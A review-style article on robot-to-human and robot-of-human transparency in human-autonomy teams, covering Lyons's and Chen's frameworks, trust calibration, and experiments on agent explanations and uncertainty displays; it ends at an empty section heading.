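# Robot-to-human and robot-of-human transparency in human-autonomy teams

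## Human-robot teams, trust, and two things a robot can disclose

Robot-to-human transparency and robot-of-human transparency are two kinds of information a machine can give the people who work with it. Robot-to-human transparency covers the machine's own goals, reasoning, limits, and view of the task and surroundings. Robot-of-human transparency covers the machine's assessment of the person, such as how busy or tired she seems, what she will probably decide, or which part of the work is hers. Joseph Lyons, then at the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research, introduced both terms in 2013. Researchers have since studied systems that disclose one kind or, occasionally, both.

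A warehouse robot packing orders beside a human packer might run short of a part and ask her for some of hers. It could add a reason (three orders are due at noon) and a caveat (it has counted the stock at its own bench but has not checked the main store). Both additions are robot-to-human transparency, and they help her judge whether the request is sound. The robot could instead tell her that its sensors register her as busy and behind on her own orders. This is robot-of-human transparency, and it bears on how the request will affect her own work.

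In May 2025 Amazon announced Vulcan, a robot with a sense of touch that can pick and stow about 75% of the types of item in the company's warehouses. Vulcan can identify an item it cannot move and ask a human partner to take over, which tells the partner about one of the robot's limits. In its account, Amazon does not mention Vulcan sending messages about the partner, such as whether she is busy.

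*Being Transparent about Transparency* (Lyons, 2013) made the case for disclosing both kinds of information. Earlier researchers had mostly treated transparency as explaining odd behaviour or reporting reliability, which Lyons thought too narrow for machines that act with some independence. Lyons hoped that fuller disclosure would keep people from relying on a machine too much or too little.

### What counts as a team

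A human-autonomy team consists of at least one person and one partly self-directed machine that depend on each other to finish a shared task. McNeese, in *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming*, also requires the machine to have its own role and a significant degree of agency. He counts 76 empirical studies that meet the criteria.

The machine's independence is the contested part. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, compare an autopilot with an autonomous drone that replaces a fighter pilot's trusted wingman. The pilot's life depends on both. But the pilot can easily verify what the autopilot does, and treats it much like any other control on the aircraft. The drone has to choose its own actions in conditions nobody specified beforehand, so the pilot needs some idea of what it is trying to do. Lyons and colleagues concede that the distinction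 is subjective, since both run on algorithms.

This matters when applying the evidence, because much of what researchers know about trust in machines comes from simpler pairings in which one operator supervises an automated aid. The packing robot falls between such an aid and a full teammate. It shares stock with the packer and either can delay the other, but it makes only narrow decisions.

### Trust and compliance

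*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help her reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she stands to lose something. Most later work in this field uses this definition. Lee and See chose the word "attitude" to distinguish trust from beliefs, intentions and behaviour. Beliefs about a machine shape a person's attitude towards it, the attitude shapes her intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust a machine but not use it because she has no time to switch it on.

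Researchers measure trust in three ways, according to *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021), a review of thirty measures. The most common is a questionnaire, which can have anywhere from one item ("how much do you trust this system?") to 40. Many researchers write their own questionnaires without validating them. The second is to observe whether people accept advice, double-check it, or take back control. The third is to measure bodily signals such as heart rate, skin conductance and gaze. Questionnaires interrupt the task, and their results do not perfectly match people's behaviour.

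Compliance, one such behaviour, means accepting a machine's request or recommendation, whether or not the machine is right. Researchers usually measure it as the share of requests that a person accepts. Some count only the cases in which the person had first reached a different judgement, because compliance is otherwise hard to distinguish from coincidental agreement. Compliance is an imperfect gauge of trust, which matters a good deal for robot-of-human transparency. Kohn and colleagues warn that people under heavy workload may comply because they lack the capacity to do anything else. A busy packer may hand over the parts to clear the message from her screen, rather than because she trusts the robot.

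Trust calibration is the match between how far a person trusts a machine and how reliable it is. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them, and give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not question a faulty navigation system for 24 hours, while the ship drifted off course and ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

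To measure calibration, a researcher needs to know how often the machine is right. The simplest method compares that figure with people's trust ratings or their acceptance rate, but the comparison can mislead. Suppose 70% of the packing robot's requests are sound, and two packers each accept 70% of the requests. Both look perfectly calibrated if the researcher compares only the rates. But a packer who accepts requests at random will decide correctly only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 for sound requests accepted, plus 0.3 × 0.3 for unsound ones refused), while one who accepts exactly the sound requests will be right every time.

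For this reason, many researchers now score each decision against the correct answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that used this method. They call accepting wrong advice "over-reliance" and rejecting correct advice "under-reliance", and argue that trust scores cannot be used to tell whether a person avoids these errors.

### Why more acceptance is not always better

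A disclosure can make people more trusting or more compliant without improving the team's performance. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarises a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations from an AI system made people more likely to accept its recommendations, whether right or wrong. Teams were no more accurate than when people saw only the system's answer and its confidence in that answer.

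A more recent result is similarly lopsided. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the designers called in human judgement on 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. The model had got 46 of them right and 76 wrong. One form of assistance from the model raised human accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions it had got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, a gain that could easily be chance. People who saw the model's outputs adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

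*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) points out that the same rise in team accuracy can come from accepting good advice more often or from getting better at telling good advice from bad. If the machine gets worse, a habit of accepting its advice becomes harmful, but the ability to tell good advice from bad remains useful.

Compliance can still improve performance. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) gave people an imperfect aid for avoiding collisions between simulated ships. Participants who learned beforehand which features of the situation the aid used complied with it more, and performed better as a result. In a second experiment, the aid displayed its confidence beside each recommendation, but this brought no benefit. More compliance helps when the advice is better than what people would have done unaided, which depends on the task and the aid as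 much as on the disclosure.

In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) conclude that designers of robots for dangerous places, such as collapsed buildings, should aim for enough trust to do the job, and should sometimes reduce trust when a robot's abilities no longer suit the task. A team can also lower the trust it needs by giving the human more control. On this view, a caveat about unchecked stock may succeed by making the packer refuse.

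### Workload and situation awareness

Workload, one of two further outcomes that recur in the experiments, is the mental demand a task places on a person. Researchers measure it with questionnaires, performance on the task or a second task, or bodily signals such as brain activity and eye movements. Idesis, Kassinopoulos and colleagues (2026) note in *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* that bodily signals can be recorded continuously without disturbing the state under study, though their value depends on how realistic the recording conditions are and how well researchers interpret the data.

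A robot may estimate a person's workload and report it back to them, but any report can also raise or lower that workload. For example, a notice that the packer is overloaded gives her one more thing to read. *Robot Transparency and Anthropomorphic Attribute Effects on Human–Robot Interactions* describes how a message that explains a robot's behaviour can save people from guessing, while a long or complicated one gives them more to process.

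Situation awareness is a person's perception of what is happening, understanding of what it means and expectation of what comes next. This three-part account comes from Mica Endsley, and *Multimodal EEG and Eye-Tracking Assessment of Perceived Mental Workload and Situation Awareness* applies it to people who monitor screens. For the packer, it would mean noticing that a tray is nearly empty, understanding that an order depends on it, and foreseeing which bench will run out first. A common test is to pause a simulation, blank the displays and question the operator about the situation. Questionnaires and eye tracking are alternatives, although a person can look at a number without taking it in.

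### When two disclosures interact

If a robot makes both kinds of disclosure, their effects may add up, or the effect of one may depend on whether the other is present. Statisticians call this dependence an interaction effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that packers accept 50% of requests that disclose nothing, 60% when the robot adds something about itself, and 60% when it adds something about the packer. The table gives three possible results for a message that includes both.

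| What the robot discloses | Effects add up | Effects reinforce each other | Effects interfere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Only about itself | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Only about the packer | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Both | 70% | 85% | 55% |

Each disclosure alone is worth 10 points, so simple addition predicts 70%. The interaction is the distance from that prediction:

interaction = both − only about itself − only about the packer + neither

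This gives 0 points in the first case, +15 in the second and −15 in the third. A result of 65% would be mild interference, even though the combined message would still do better than either part alone. The formula also works for disclosures that lower acceptance, as an honest caveat often might. It needs all four rows because an experimenter who compares only "both" with "neither" can see that the combined message had some effect, but not which part produced it or whether the parts affected each other.

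The table counts acceptances, so a higher figure is not necessarily better. If only 60 of every 100 requests were sound, packers who accepted 85 would make at least 25 mistakes.

Many experimenters report such results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. Acceptance of 50% means odds of 1, 60% means odds of 1.5 (60 divided by 40), and 85% means odds of about 5.7. An odds ratio is the odds in one condition divided by the odds in another, so a value of 1 means no difference. Going from 50% to 85% gives an odds ratio of 5.7, although acceptance has become only 1.7 times as common. Readers often confuse these two ratios. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* discusses a study of subsidised malaria tests with an odds ratio of 2.7, where people who received the subsidy were 1.45 times as likely to take a test.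 *Distributional interaction* explains that the choice of scale can also affect interactions, since one may appear in odds ratios but not in ratios of percentages.

Some earlier studies looked for interactions between other pairs of disclosures. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* varied how much an automated aid revealed about its workings and whether it displayed its confidence. The researchers expected that the two might interact. Greater transparency made people's use of the aid more accurate, but the confidence information did not. Because both disclosures were about the machine, the experiment could not show what happens when a machine also reports on its user.

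A packer who learns that the packing robot has registered her backlog may take its caveat about the main store more seriously, because she now has a reason to look for another source of parts. Or the information about her backlog may distract her from the caveat, so that she considers only how the request would affect her own work and not whether it was sound. Only experiments can settle which of these happens, and they have to test whether the two kinds of disclosure together have an effect that neither has alone.

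## How Lyons and Chen divided transparency

Researchers working for the US military produced two schemes for classifying what robots tell people. In 2013, Lyons sorted these messages by subject, such as whether a packing robot's message is about the robot or the packer. In 2014, Jessie Chen and her colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory sorted them by depth. The packing robot might report only that it is short of a part, or it might add why the part matters and what will happen without it.

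### Four models of the robot

Lyons divides robot-to-human transparency into four "models", each of them a body of information that users need about the robot or its situation.

The intentional model covers why the robot exists and the broad principles that guide how it deals with people. Lyons compares these principles to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. If a robot can override a human order, for instance, its users should know when and why it might do so. A robot's appearance may convey some of its purpose (a cleaning robot might resemble a maid), but the automation inside a car has no body of its own.

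The task model covers what the robot is doing, its progress, its capabilities and its mistakes. Lyons's example is a search-and-rescue robot that has to find the site of an emergency, work out a route, travel there, search for victims, check them for signs of life, notify the emergency services and return to base. If the robot hovers over one spot for a long time and reports that it is checking a victim for signs of life, the operator can leave it alone, but something has gone wrong if it reports that it is returning to base.

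The analytical model covers how the robot reaches its decisions. Lyons describes a robot that locates emergencies by combining satellite images with readings from ground sensors. If the operator knows this and also knows that the ground sensors have been compromised, which is information the robot lacks, the operator can steer the robot by hand.

The environment model covers terrain, weather, threats and time pressure. For example, if a robot has to climb to avoid hostilities below, it can report that its sensors work less well at that height, so that its teammates can trust its findings a little less.

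These models overlap. Under the task model, Lyons also describes a robot whose sensors are worse at detecting signs of life in the mountains, which is much like the warning about altitude. Designers can ignore the overlap, but it makes it harder for experimenters to vary one model while holding the others constant.

### Two models of the human

Robot-of-human transparency has two parts, because Lyons includes the person's dealings with the robot as well as the person herself.

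The teamwork model covers who is responsible for what. Lyons borrows a framework that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, which splits a job into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Machines can take over more or less of the work. Lyons wants the robot to show which tasks are its own and which are the human's, and how much autonomy it currently has. His example is a person who supervises several robots and switches them between levels of autonomy as time runs short. The supervisor can predict what each robot will do only if she knows its current level.

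The human state model covers a person's cognitive, emotional and physical condition. In Lyons's examples, a robot that senses its partner is overloaded might recommend taking on more of the work while she recovers. If it senses frustration, anger or fear, it might ask whether she needs help or more information. If it senses fatigue, it might alert her, or even take control where her tiredness could cause an accident. Lyons notes that car makers were already developing systems of this last kind.

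In these examples the robot mostly responds to the person's condition, and it is not always clear how much it tells her. Lyons and Havig (2014), in *Transparency in a Human-Machine Context*, say more explicitly that the human state model should display measures such as workload, stress and performance trends.

### Training, displays and the trouble with novices

People can learn these things before or while they work with a robot, so Lyons proposes both training and better interfaces. Instruction about the system suits the intentional and analytical models, which describe the robot in general. Practice alongside the robot suits the task, environment and teamwork models, and shows people how the robot adapts to their condition. Lyons especially wants training to show where a robot fails. He cites a 2007 experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman in which people were better at judging when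 to rely on automation if it was unreliable, and became complacent if it was highly reliable.

The interface can be a visual display, an exchange in speech or text, or the robot's gestures and expressions. Lyons warns that a crowded or unintuitive display may confuse people. He also cites an experiment in which people trusted an automated aid more and performed better when its messages were patient rather than impatient.

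Lyons and Havig also sketch some displays. One is a flow diagram of the job that marks the current step and shows which steps belong to the robot and which to the person. Another, like a hospital status board, lists each robot's fuel and other signs of health. A robot that has departed from its plan would give a short debrief explaining when and why the mission changed and what the change achieved. Lyons and Havig offer these as ideas for discussion and later testing. They sketch no comparable display for workload or stress, the part of the scheme that would show people something about themselves.

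Lyons also cautions researchers about studies in which novices use a robot briefly, because novices often know little about what the robot is for and how it reasons. A deeper understanding might change how they see the robot and how much they rely on it. This is a fair objection to much of the evidence on transparency. A message that helps someone in their first hour with a robot could be useless to a packer who has worked beside it for a year, and experiments with novices cannot show which messages would still help experienced users.

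Lyons later returned to the point in *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming* (2021), written with Holder, Huang and others. The paper describes how people's understanding of a machine can grow, break down and recover at every stage, from early design and marketing to training, daily use and software updates. For example, an update can make earlier training incorrect.

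### Chen's three levels

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, started from the person's understanding. The SAT model (the initials come from the report's title) matches a level of disclosure to each of the three steps in Endsley's account of situation awareness:

- At level 1 the agent, which may be a robot or a piece of software, discloses its current state, goals and plans. This helps the person perceive what it is doing.
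- At level 2 it discloses its reasoning and the constraints it has taken into account. This helps her comprehend why.
- At level 3 it discloses what it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain it is. This helps her project the outcome.

Chen's model drew mainly on Endsley's work. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) also lists as sources a framework that describes software agents by their beliefs, desires and intentions; Lee's advice to display a system's purpose, process and performance; and the 2014 paper by Lyons and Havig. The two schemes are therefore not wholly independent.

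Endsley's steps build on one another, whereas the SAT levels are separate kinds of information, so a display could in principle show a forecast without any reasoning. Experimenters have usually combined the levels, adding level 2 to level 1 and then level 3 to both. The SAT levels also describe information on the screen, while situation awareness is the person's understanding.

Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues (2019), in *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication*, describe SAT as similar to Endsley's model, but from the agent's side. The operator sees how the agent represents the world and compares this with what she knows. In an example from Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, an agent reports that its plan satisfies three constraints. The operator has an intelligence report that the agent cannot see, and knows that the third constraint no longer matters, so she tells the agent to ignore it. If the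 agent had shown her only the plan, she might not have noticed that a better one was available. Lyons's case of the compromised ground sensors is similar.

One system that Chen's group studied, the Autonomous Squad Member, was a simulated robotic mule that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. Besides information about itself and its task, its display showed what it perceived the soldiers to be doing. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues treat this information about the soldiers as level 1 and as a first step towards transparency in both directions. But every version of the display they compared included it, so their results cannot show whether it helped.

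### The 2016 paper and the 2018 revision

Some later writers, including Philippe Rauffet, a specialist in human-machine cooperation at the Université Bretagne Sud, cite "Chen et al. (2016)" alongside Lyons for the idea that machines should also be transparent about people. The bibliography of Rauffet's *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2021) lists this work as *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency*, a four-page paper by Chen, Barnes and colleagues for a conference on intelligent user interfaces.

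Two papers, one of four pages and one of two, share the title *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* and are easy to confuse. According to the abstract of the four-page paper, teams performed better and people calibrated their trust more appropriately as the agent became more transparent. The two-page paper, by Chen, Selkowitz and colleagues (2017), was for a robotics conference. Its abstract mentions an expanded SAT model with "Teamwork Transparency", which is closer to the point for which Rauffet cites Chen. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, by Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), was for another conference, held in 2016. The terms "robot-to-human" and "robot-of-human" are Lyons's. The long 2018 article is the source for how Chen's group brought the human into SAT.

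Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues add teamwork transparency and bidirectional transparency. In teamwork transparency, which they credit to Lyons, the agent conveys which tasks are the human's, which are its own and which need both of them. In bidirectional transparency, the human also discloses her goals, reasoning and expectations to the agent, because it needs information about her intentions and constraints to improve its plans.

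They call the result the Dynamic SAT model because the information has to change as the mission does. They illustrate this with an imaginary autonomous vehicle that must visit a tree and a sign. It decides to go to the tree first, which determines what it predicts and which obstacles matter. An obstruction on the way changes the prediction. The vehicle uses this experience to avoid the obstruction when it heads for the sign, but gets stuck in a mud puddle. Its position no longer matches its forecast, so it adopts a new goal of getting out of the mud. Its reasoning and predictions also change, so a teammate who had read only the initial plan would be wrong about all three levels.

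The person can also intervene at any time to change the plan, question the reasoning or correct the forecast. Barnes and colleagues describe an agent that has sent a ground robot to watch a bridge. The robot falls behind schedule while the need to watch the bridge becomes more urgent. The operator can tell the agent to give more weight to timeliness and then review its revised plan, or she can propose sending a drone and ask the agent to work out the consequences. The human remains the senior partner, and the agent may not rewrite her plans.

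The revision is much closer to Lyons's teamwork model than to his human state model. It covers roles, responsibilities and abilities, and gives designers little guidance on whether a robot should tell someone she seems tired.

### Subject and depth together

Rauffet describes Lyons's scheme as dimensions and Chen's as levels. Lyons classifies disclosures by subject and Chen classifies them by depth, so a designer can use the two schemes together. The grid below combines them for the packing robot, using invented details. Its two right-hand columns both cover robot-of-human transparency.

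| | About the robot and its task | About the packer's state | About who does what |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Level 1: state and plans** | The robot is packing three orders and is one hinge short | The packer is busy and behind on her own orders | The robot packs sturdy items and she packs fragile ones |
| **Level 2: reasoning** | It is asking for her hinge because all three orders are due at noon | Her pace has dropped and unpacked orders are piling up at her bench | The robot's gripper can crack glass |
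| **Level 3: projection and uncertainty** | With the hinge it will finish by 11:50, but it has not checked the main store for others | At this pace she will finish 20 minutes late, though the camera cannot show why she slowed down | If a large order of glassware arrives, more of the work will fall to her |

Nobody would want all nine messages at once, but the grid makes it easier to see what a given robot leaves out. It also shows why comparing two kinds of disclosure can go wrong. If a robot gives a bare fact about itself and a detailed forecast about the packer, any difference in her response might come from the subject or the depth.

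Chen's levels don't fit perfectly here because they describe an agent's own decisions, and "reasoning" becomes ambiguous when the subject is a person. It could mean the robot's evidence that the packer is behind, or the reason she is behind. The grid gives the evidence, which is usually all a robot has. The evidence is still useful to the packer because she can check it against what she knows, such as that she slowed down only to wait for more tape.

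Lyons's four models of the robot also fall at different levels of Chen's scheme. The analytical model is largely level 2, while a warning about unreliable sensors belongs at least partly to level 3. Crossing all six of Lyons's models with Chen's levels would therefore make some cells redundant, and others would make little sense. The grid works better with his two broad kinds of transparency, robot-to-human and robot-of-human.

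### Sensing, acting and telling

When a robot detects that a person is overloaded, it may act on that information without comment, but it provides robot-of-human transparency only if it tells her.

If the packing robot uses a camera to estimate that the packer is behind, it might do nothing more. It might also delay its request for a hinge until she catches up, without telling her why, or display its estimate on her screen and then either delay the request or make it anyway. If the robot delays silently, she is spared an interruption but may wonder why it has stopped working. If its estimate is wrong, she can't correct it, because she doesn't know the robot made it. A robot that asks whether she needs help, as in Lyons's example, hints at what it has sensed without telling her outright.

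An exercise robot for older people shows how easily these kinds of transparency overlap. *A transparency-based action model implemented in a robotic physical trainer for improved HRI* (Aharony, Krakovski and Edan, 2024) describes two versions of Gymmy, a robot that demonstrates upper-body exercises and follows the user's movements with a depth camera. In the "Low" version, Gymmy picked the number of repetitions at random. In the "High" version, it set the number according to how well the user was doing and what the user had told it. It also explained the whole session at the start and gave reasons for changes, announcing, for example, that it was adding repetitions because the previous exercise had gone well.

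Twenty-one residents of an independent living facility tried both versions and found the High version more useful and easier to use. They also had a better attitude towards it. Aharony and colleagues describe this version as adding robot-of-human transparency, but they use the term for what the robot learns by monitoring the user and how it responds, as well as for what it reports. The residents may have liked the explanations, or they may have preferred a suitable number of repetitions to a random one. Even the Low version counted the user's correct repetitions, which is arguably a report about the human. To isolate the effect of reporting, an experimenter would need to compare two robots that sense the same things and adjust the exercise in the same way, but only one of which tells the user about it.

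Rauffet, whose research includes estimating operators' mental workload from physiological and behavioural data, compares a system that tells people about themselves to the magic mirror in *Snow White*. It could help operators notice their limits in time to act. But an operator who is told she is overloaded may think the system is wrong, believe that a little more effort will be enough, or resent the message. Rauffet leaves open whether the system should be blunt or subtle, how polite it should be, and whether it should appeal to reason or feeling.

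### What the human tells the robot

The packer can also give the robot information about herself and her work, such as by pressing a button to show that she is busy or telling it that the noon orders matter most. This is human-to-robot communication, not robot-of-human transparency, even though the information is about her. If the robot displays "busy" because it detected a pile of orders on camera, it is disclosing something it inferred, but if it displays "busy" because she pressed the button, it is only confirming that it received her message.

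Aharony and colleagues use separate terms for the two kinds of transparency, though the High version of Gymmy combined them. Halfway through a session, it asked users whether they wanted more repetitions, fewer or the same number. As Rauffet points out, both Lyons's scheme and the original SAT model cover only communication from machine to human. The 2018 revision of SAT added communication from human to machine.

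The word "bidirectional" can obscure the difference between what information is about and who sends it. A robot that reports on both itself and its human partner still sends information in only one direction. The two directions work well together, since a person who can see what a robot has inferred about her can correct it. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues recommend letting people adjust each part of what the agent displays, including its understanding of their tasks. They suggest a chat box as one way for an operator to supply this information, but note that it would require either considerable training for the operator or an agent that understands ordinary language well.

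### Which combination works best?

Near the end of his thesis for the habilitation, a French qualification for supervising doctoral research, Rauffet sets out directions for future work. One diagram is captioned "What is the best combination of robot-TO and robot-OF-human transparency?" He proposes to study how settings of the two can be combined, and whether they have beneficial interaction effects on the team's performance and on trust in the robot. He suggests the answer could help designers calibrate operators' trust in the robot. The thesis does not report an experiment that answers the question.

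A hypothetical case from Rauffet gives a reason to expect the two kinds of transparency to interact. An operator is annoyed that an AI system has taken over a task she can easily do. The system's behaviour makes sense to her once she learns that it judged her too busy with something else, so information about her explains the machine's decision. If this is common, a robot's account of its actions might be more useful when it comes with an account of the person's state. One sentence can also provide both kinds of transparency. "The robot is taking this order because you are overloaded" gives both the robot's reasoning and its assessment of the packer, so an experimenter who removed the second half would also remove the explanation.

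Rauffet's worries about robot-of-human transparency, however, suggest that an operator who rejects what the system reports about her may also have less trust in what it reports about itself.

In *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) later made a similar but slightly different proposal. They pair transparency with "human awareness", a robot's ability to interpret people's gaze, intentions and emotions, and argue that each needs the other. Without human awareness, a robot will fail to suit its explanations to its audience, perhaps giving a casual user detail that only a developer needs. If a robot has fine social skills but no transparency, people may trust it blindly and more than its abilities warrant.

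Human awareness in this sense means that the robot senses people and uses what it perceives to choose a better explanation. It need not tell the person what it has perceived. Mazzola and colleagues make their argument in a position paper, without an experiment. A researcher could test it by varying how well the robot perceives people and how much it explains, but to answer Rauffet's question, she would have to vary how much the robot tells people about what it has perceived.

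## Experiments in which the agent explained only itself and its situation

Judging the combined effect of robot-to-human and robot-of-human transparency requires knowing what robot-to-human transparency does alone. Much of the evidence comes from military research in which a person at a computer supervises simulated vehicles and a software agent recommends what the vehicles should do. The amount of information the agent discloses varies by condition, but it covers only the agent itself, its plans and the surroundings.

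### A planning agent that was sometimes wrong

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) put participants in charge of a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission the agent offered two plans and recommended plan A, which was the wrong choice in three missions out of eight. Participants had to weigh speed, coverage and the vehicles' capabilities against what their commander wanted. Before each mission they also received four messages, such as patrol reports and vehicle updates, two of them relevant. A careful participant therefore had some grounds for overruling the agent.

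The agent's display came in three versions. The first showed only the plan. The second added the agent's reasoning, in a text box and in a wheel-shaped graphic whose wedges stood for factors such as speed and coverage. The third also showed uncertainty by making a wedge or a vehicle's icon transparent and describing the problem in words, for example that the effect of fog on speed was uncertain. The reasoning and uncertainty information correspond roughly to Chen's second and third levels.

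*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed this experiment and four others for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. The first two columns of figures below come from that review. The last two combine them, on the basis that plan A was right in five of every eight missions.

| What the agent disclosed | Accepted plan A when it was right | Rejected plan A when it was wrong | Correct decisions overall | Accepted plan A overall |
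|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 76% | 55% | 68% | 64% |
| Plan and reasoning | 87% | 67% | 80% | 67% |
| Plan, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% | 63% |

Participants' overall acceptance rate hardly changed and stayed close to the 62.5% of missions in which plan A was right. Comparing only those two rates would not show that participants got better at picking which recommendations to accept, which raised correct decisions by 18 points.

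Seeing the agent's reasoning helped participants make both correct acceptances and correct rejections. Adding its uncertainty made no reliable difference to correct acceptances but raised correct rejections by 14 points, which Bhaskara takes as a sign that it encouraged people to question the agent. Participants never saw the uncertainty without the reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether the uncertainty would have helped on its own.

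The trust questionnaire asked separately about the agent's analysis of information and its choice of plan. Participants trusted its choices more when they saw everything than when they saw only the plan. The middle version did not differ reliably from either. Trust in the agent's analysis was similar across versions, as Mercado and colleagues had expected, because the supporting information was always accurate even when the recommendation was wrong. The experiment did not test faulty explanations, which real robots will sometimes give.

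Fuller disclosure did not slow participants or increase their reported workload, and they found both fuller displays easier to use than the basic one.

### Mixed results from disclosing uncertainty

Later experimenters did not consistently find the same benefit from showing the agent's uncertainty. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) describes a similar planning agent that always gave its reasoning. One version added a forecast of how well each plan would do, and another added both the forecast and the agent's uncertainty. When the agent stated its uncertainty, it also stated what it had assumed. In one mission, for example, it did not know how long a search for a man would take and assumed the search would be quick. Participants correctly accepted the agent's advice most often with the version that included uncertainty, but they rated that version the least usable. Bhaskara notes that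 the researchers did not report whether these differences were statistically significant.

Selkowitz and colleagues' 2016 experiment, which Bhaskara also reviews, used the Autonomous Squad Member, the simulated robotic mule. Participants watched it deal with obstacles, and the researchers paused the simulation to test their situation awareness. Participants who saw the robot's reasoning and forecasts understood its reasoning better than those who saw the reasoning without forecasts. They were also better at predicting what would happen and trusted the robot more. When the display also included uncertainty, scores did not differ reliably from those in any other condition, so this is weak evidence that showing uncertainty does harm.

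In Wright and colleagues' 2016 experiment, an agent advised participants on rerouting a convoy. Participants wrongly accepted its advice less often when it gave a reason, such as dense fog on the original route. This benefit disappeared when the agent also stated how old its information was (one hour, for example). Stating the age seemed to make the advice more ambiguous, although it is not a statement of the agent's uncertainty. Participants trusted the agent least when it gave a reason but not the information's age, which was also when they wrongly accepted its advice least often.

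An earlier experiment by Wright and colleagues showed a similar pattern. Participants guided a squad of soldiers and a robot along a route. They used the least fuel when the agent showed its reasoning, more when it added predictions about resources, and more still when it gave only basic information. Battery use did not follow this pattern. The extra information also made participants spend longer at each checkpoint.

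Three of the five studies included a workload questionnaire and none of the three found an increase, though it is still possible that too much information overwhelms people, as Bhaskara suggests. The mixed results may have more to do with whether people could use the information. Mercado's participants had a second plan available and needed to recognise when the first was wrong, so a specific doubt about the first plan was useful to them. People watching the robotic mule had no such choice to make, and the convoy participants had to work out for themselves what an hour-old report implied. This explanation is tentative because the studies also differed in their displays and tasks.

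The findings on trust are just as hard to reconcile. In their paper on two Army studies, Chen and colleagues report that trust rose with transparency but did not rise further when the agent also conveyed uncertainty. In Mercado's experiment, the rise was reliable only when the agent conveyed uncertainty.

### Errors and unexpected behaviour

An explanation cannot make up for a robot's poor performance. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019) describes another experiment, led by Julia Wright, with the Autonomous Squad Member. Participants watched teams of simulated soldiers and a robot cross a training course. The robot sometimes misunderstood events that the soldiers always responded to correctly. It always explained what it was doing, why, and what it expected to happen, and in some trials it also gave the logic behind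 its decisions.

People who saw the robot make a mistake trusted it less and rated it as less reliable, however much it explained. Their ratings slowly recovered if it made no more mistakes, but they remained less confident in their own judgements of its reliability than people who had never seen it fail. Explaining the underlying logic raised trust only in how the robot gathered and filtered information.

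This limits what transparency can do for trust, but it is not necessarily a failure of transparency. A robot that makes mistakes deserves a lower rating, and an explanation that hid the mistakes would make calibration worse. Even the less transparent robot explained a good deal, so the two conditions differed only slightly in how much information they gave.

Explanations can do more when a robot's behaviour is merely surprising. In *The Journey or the Destination*, Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) asked 82 people, mostly students, to follow a four-legged robot through a virtual military mission. Participants had to reach a supply drop on time while counting barrels that might contain explosives. In training, the robot led them across a bridge as planned, but in the mission it turned off the route before they could see the river.

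Half the participants worked with a silent robot. The others heard regular updates, including one at the turn saying that the river had dried up and a faster route was available. For half of each group, the detour got the team there two minutes early. For the rest, the riverbed contained quicksand and the mission failed.

Participants rated the robot's trustworthiness from 1 to 7 several times. Ratings of the silent robot dropped when it left the route, while ratings of the talking robot held steady, which left a gap of 1.2 points. The gap was still 0.8 points at the end. By then the mission's outcome had a larger effect. Participants whose mission succeeded rated the robot 1.6 points higher than those whose mission failed.

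Kox and colleagues had expected explanations to reduce the loss of trust after a bad outcome, but failure lowered trust in the robot by about as much whether or not it had explained itself. The effects of explanation and failure appeared to be additive. With only about 20 people in each of the four groups, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest interaction.

The explanation also kept trust stable before anyone knew whether the detour would work. For the participants whose mission failed, the explanation was partly false, because the river had not fully dried up. A robot that confidently explains a bad decision can therefore keep trust it doesn't deserve, at least until people see the result.

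Workload ratings and barrel counts were no different with the talking robot. One weakness is that the other robot had no voice, so people may have responded partly to the voice itself. Kox and colleagues think this unlikely, since the talking robot's routine updates made no difference to trust during training, when everything went to plan. Participants also had to follow the robot wherever it went, so the experiment measured trust but not compliance.

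In a similar experiment, Glawe, Kremer and colleagues (*Trust and Human Autonomy after Cobot Failures*, 2025) tested how 39 people in virtual reality responded when a cobot, a robot designed to work close to humans, actually failed. The failures lowered people's trust and their sense of autonomy, and more severe failures reduced trust more. When the cobot communicated openly about the failure and what would happen next, it partly restored both.

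### The ship-maintenance adviser

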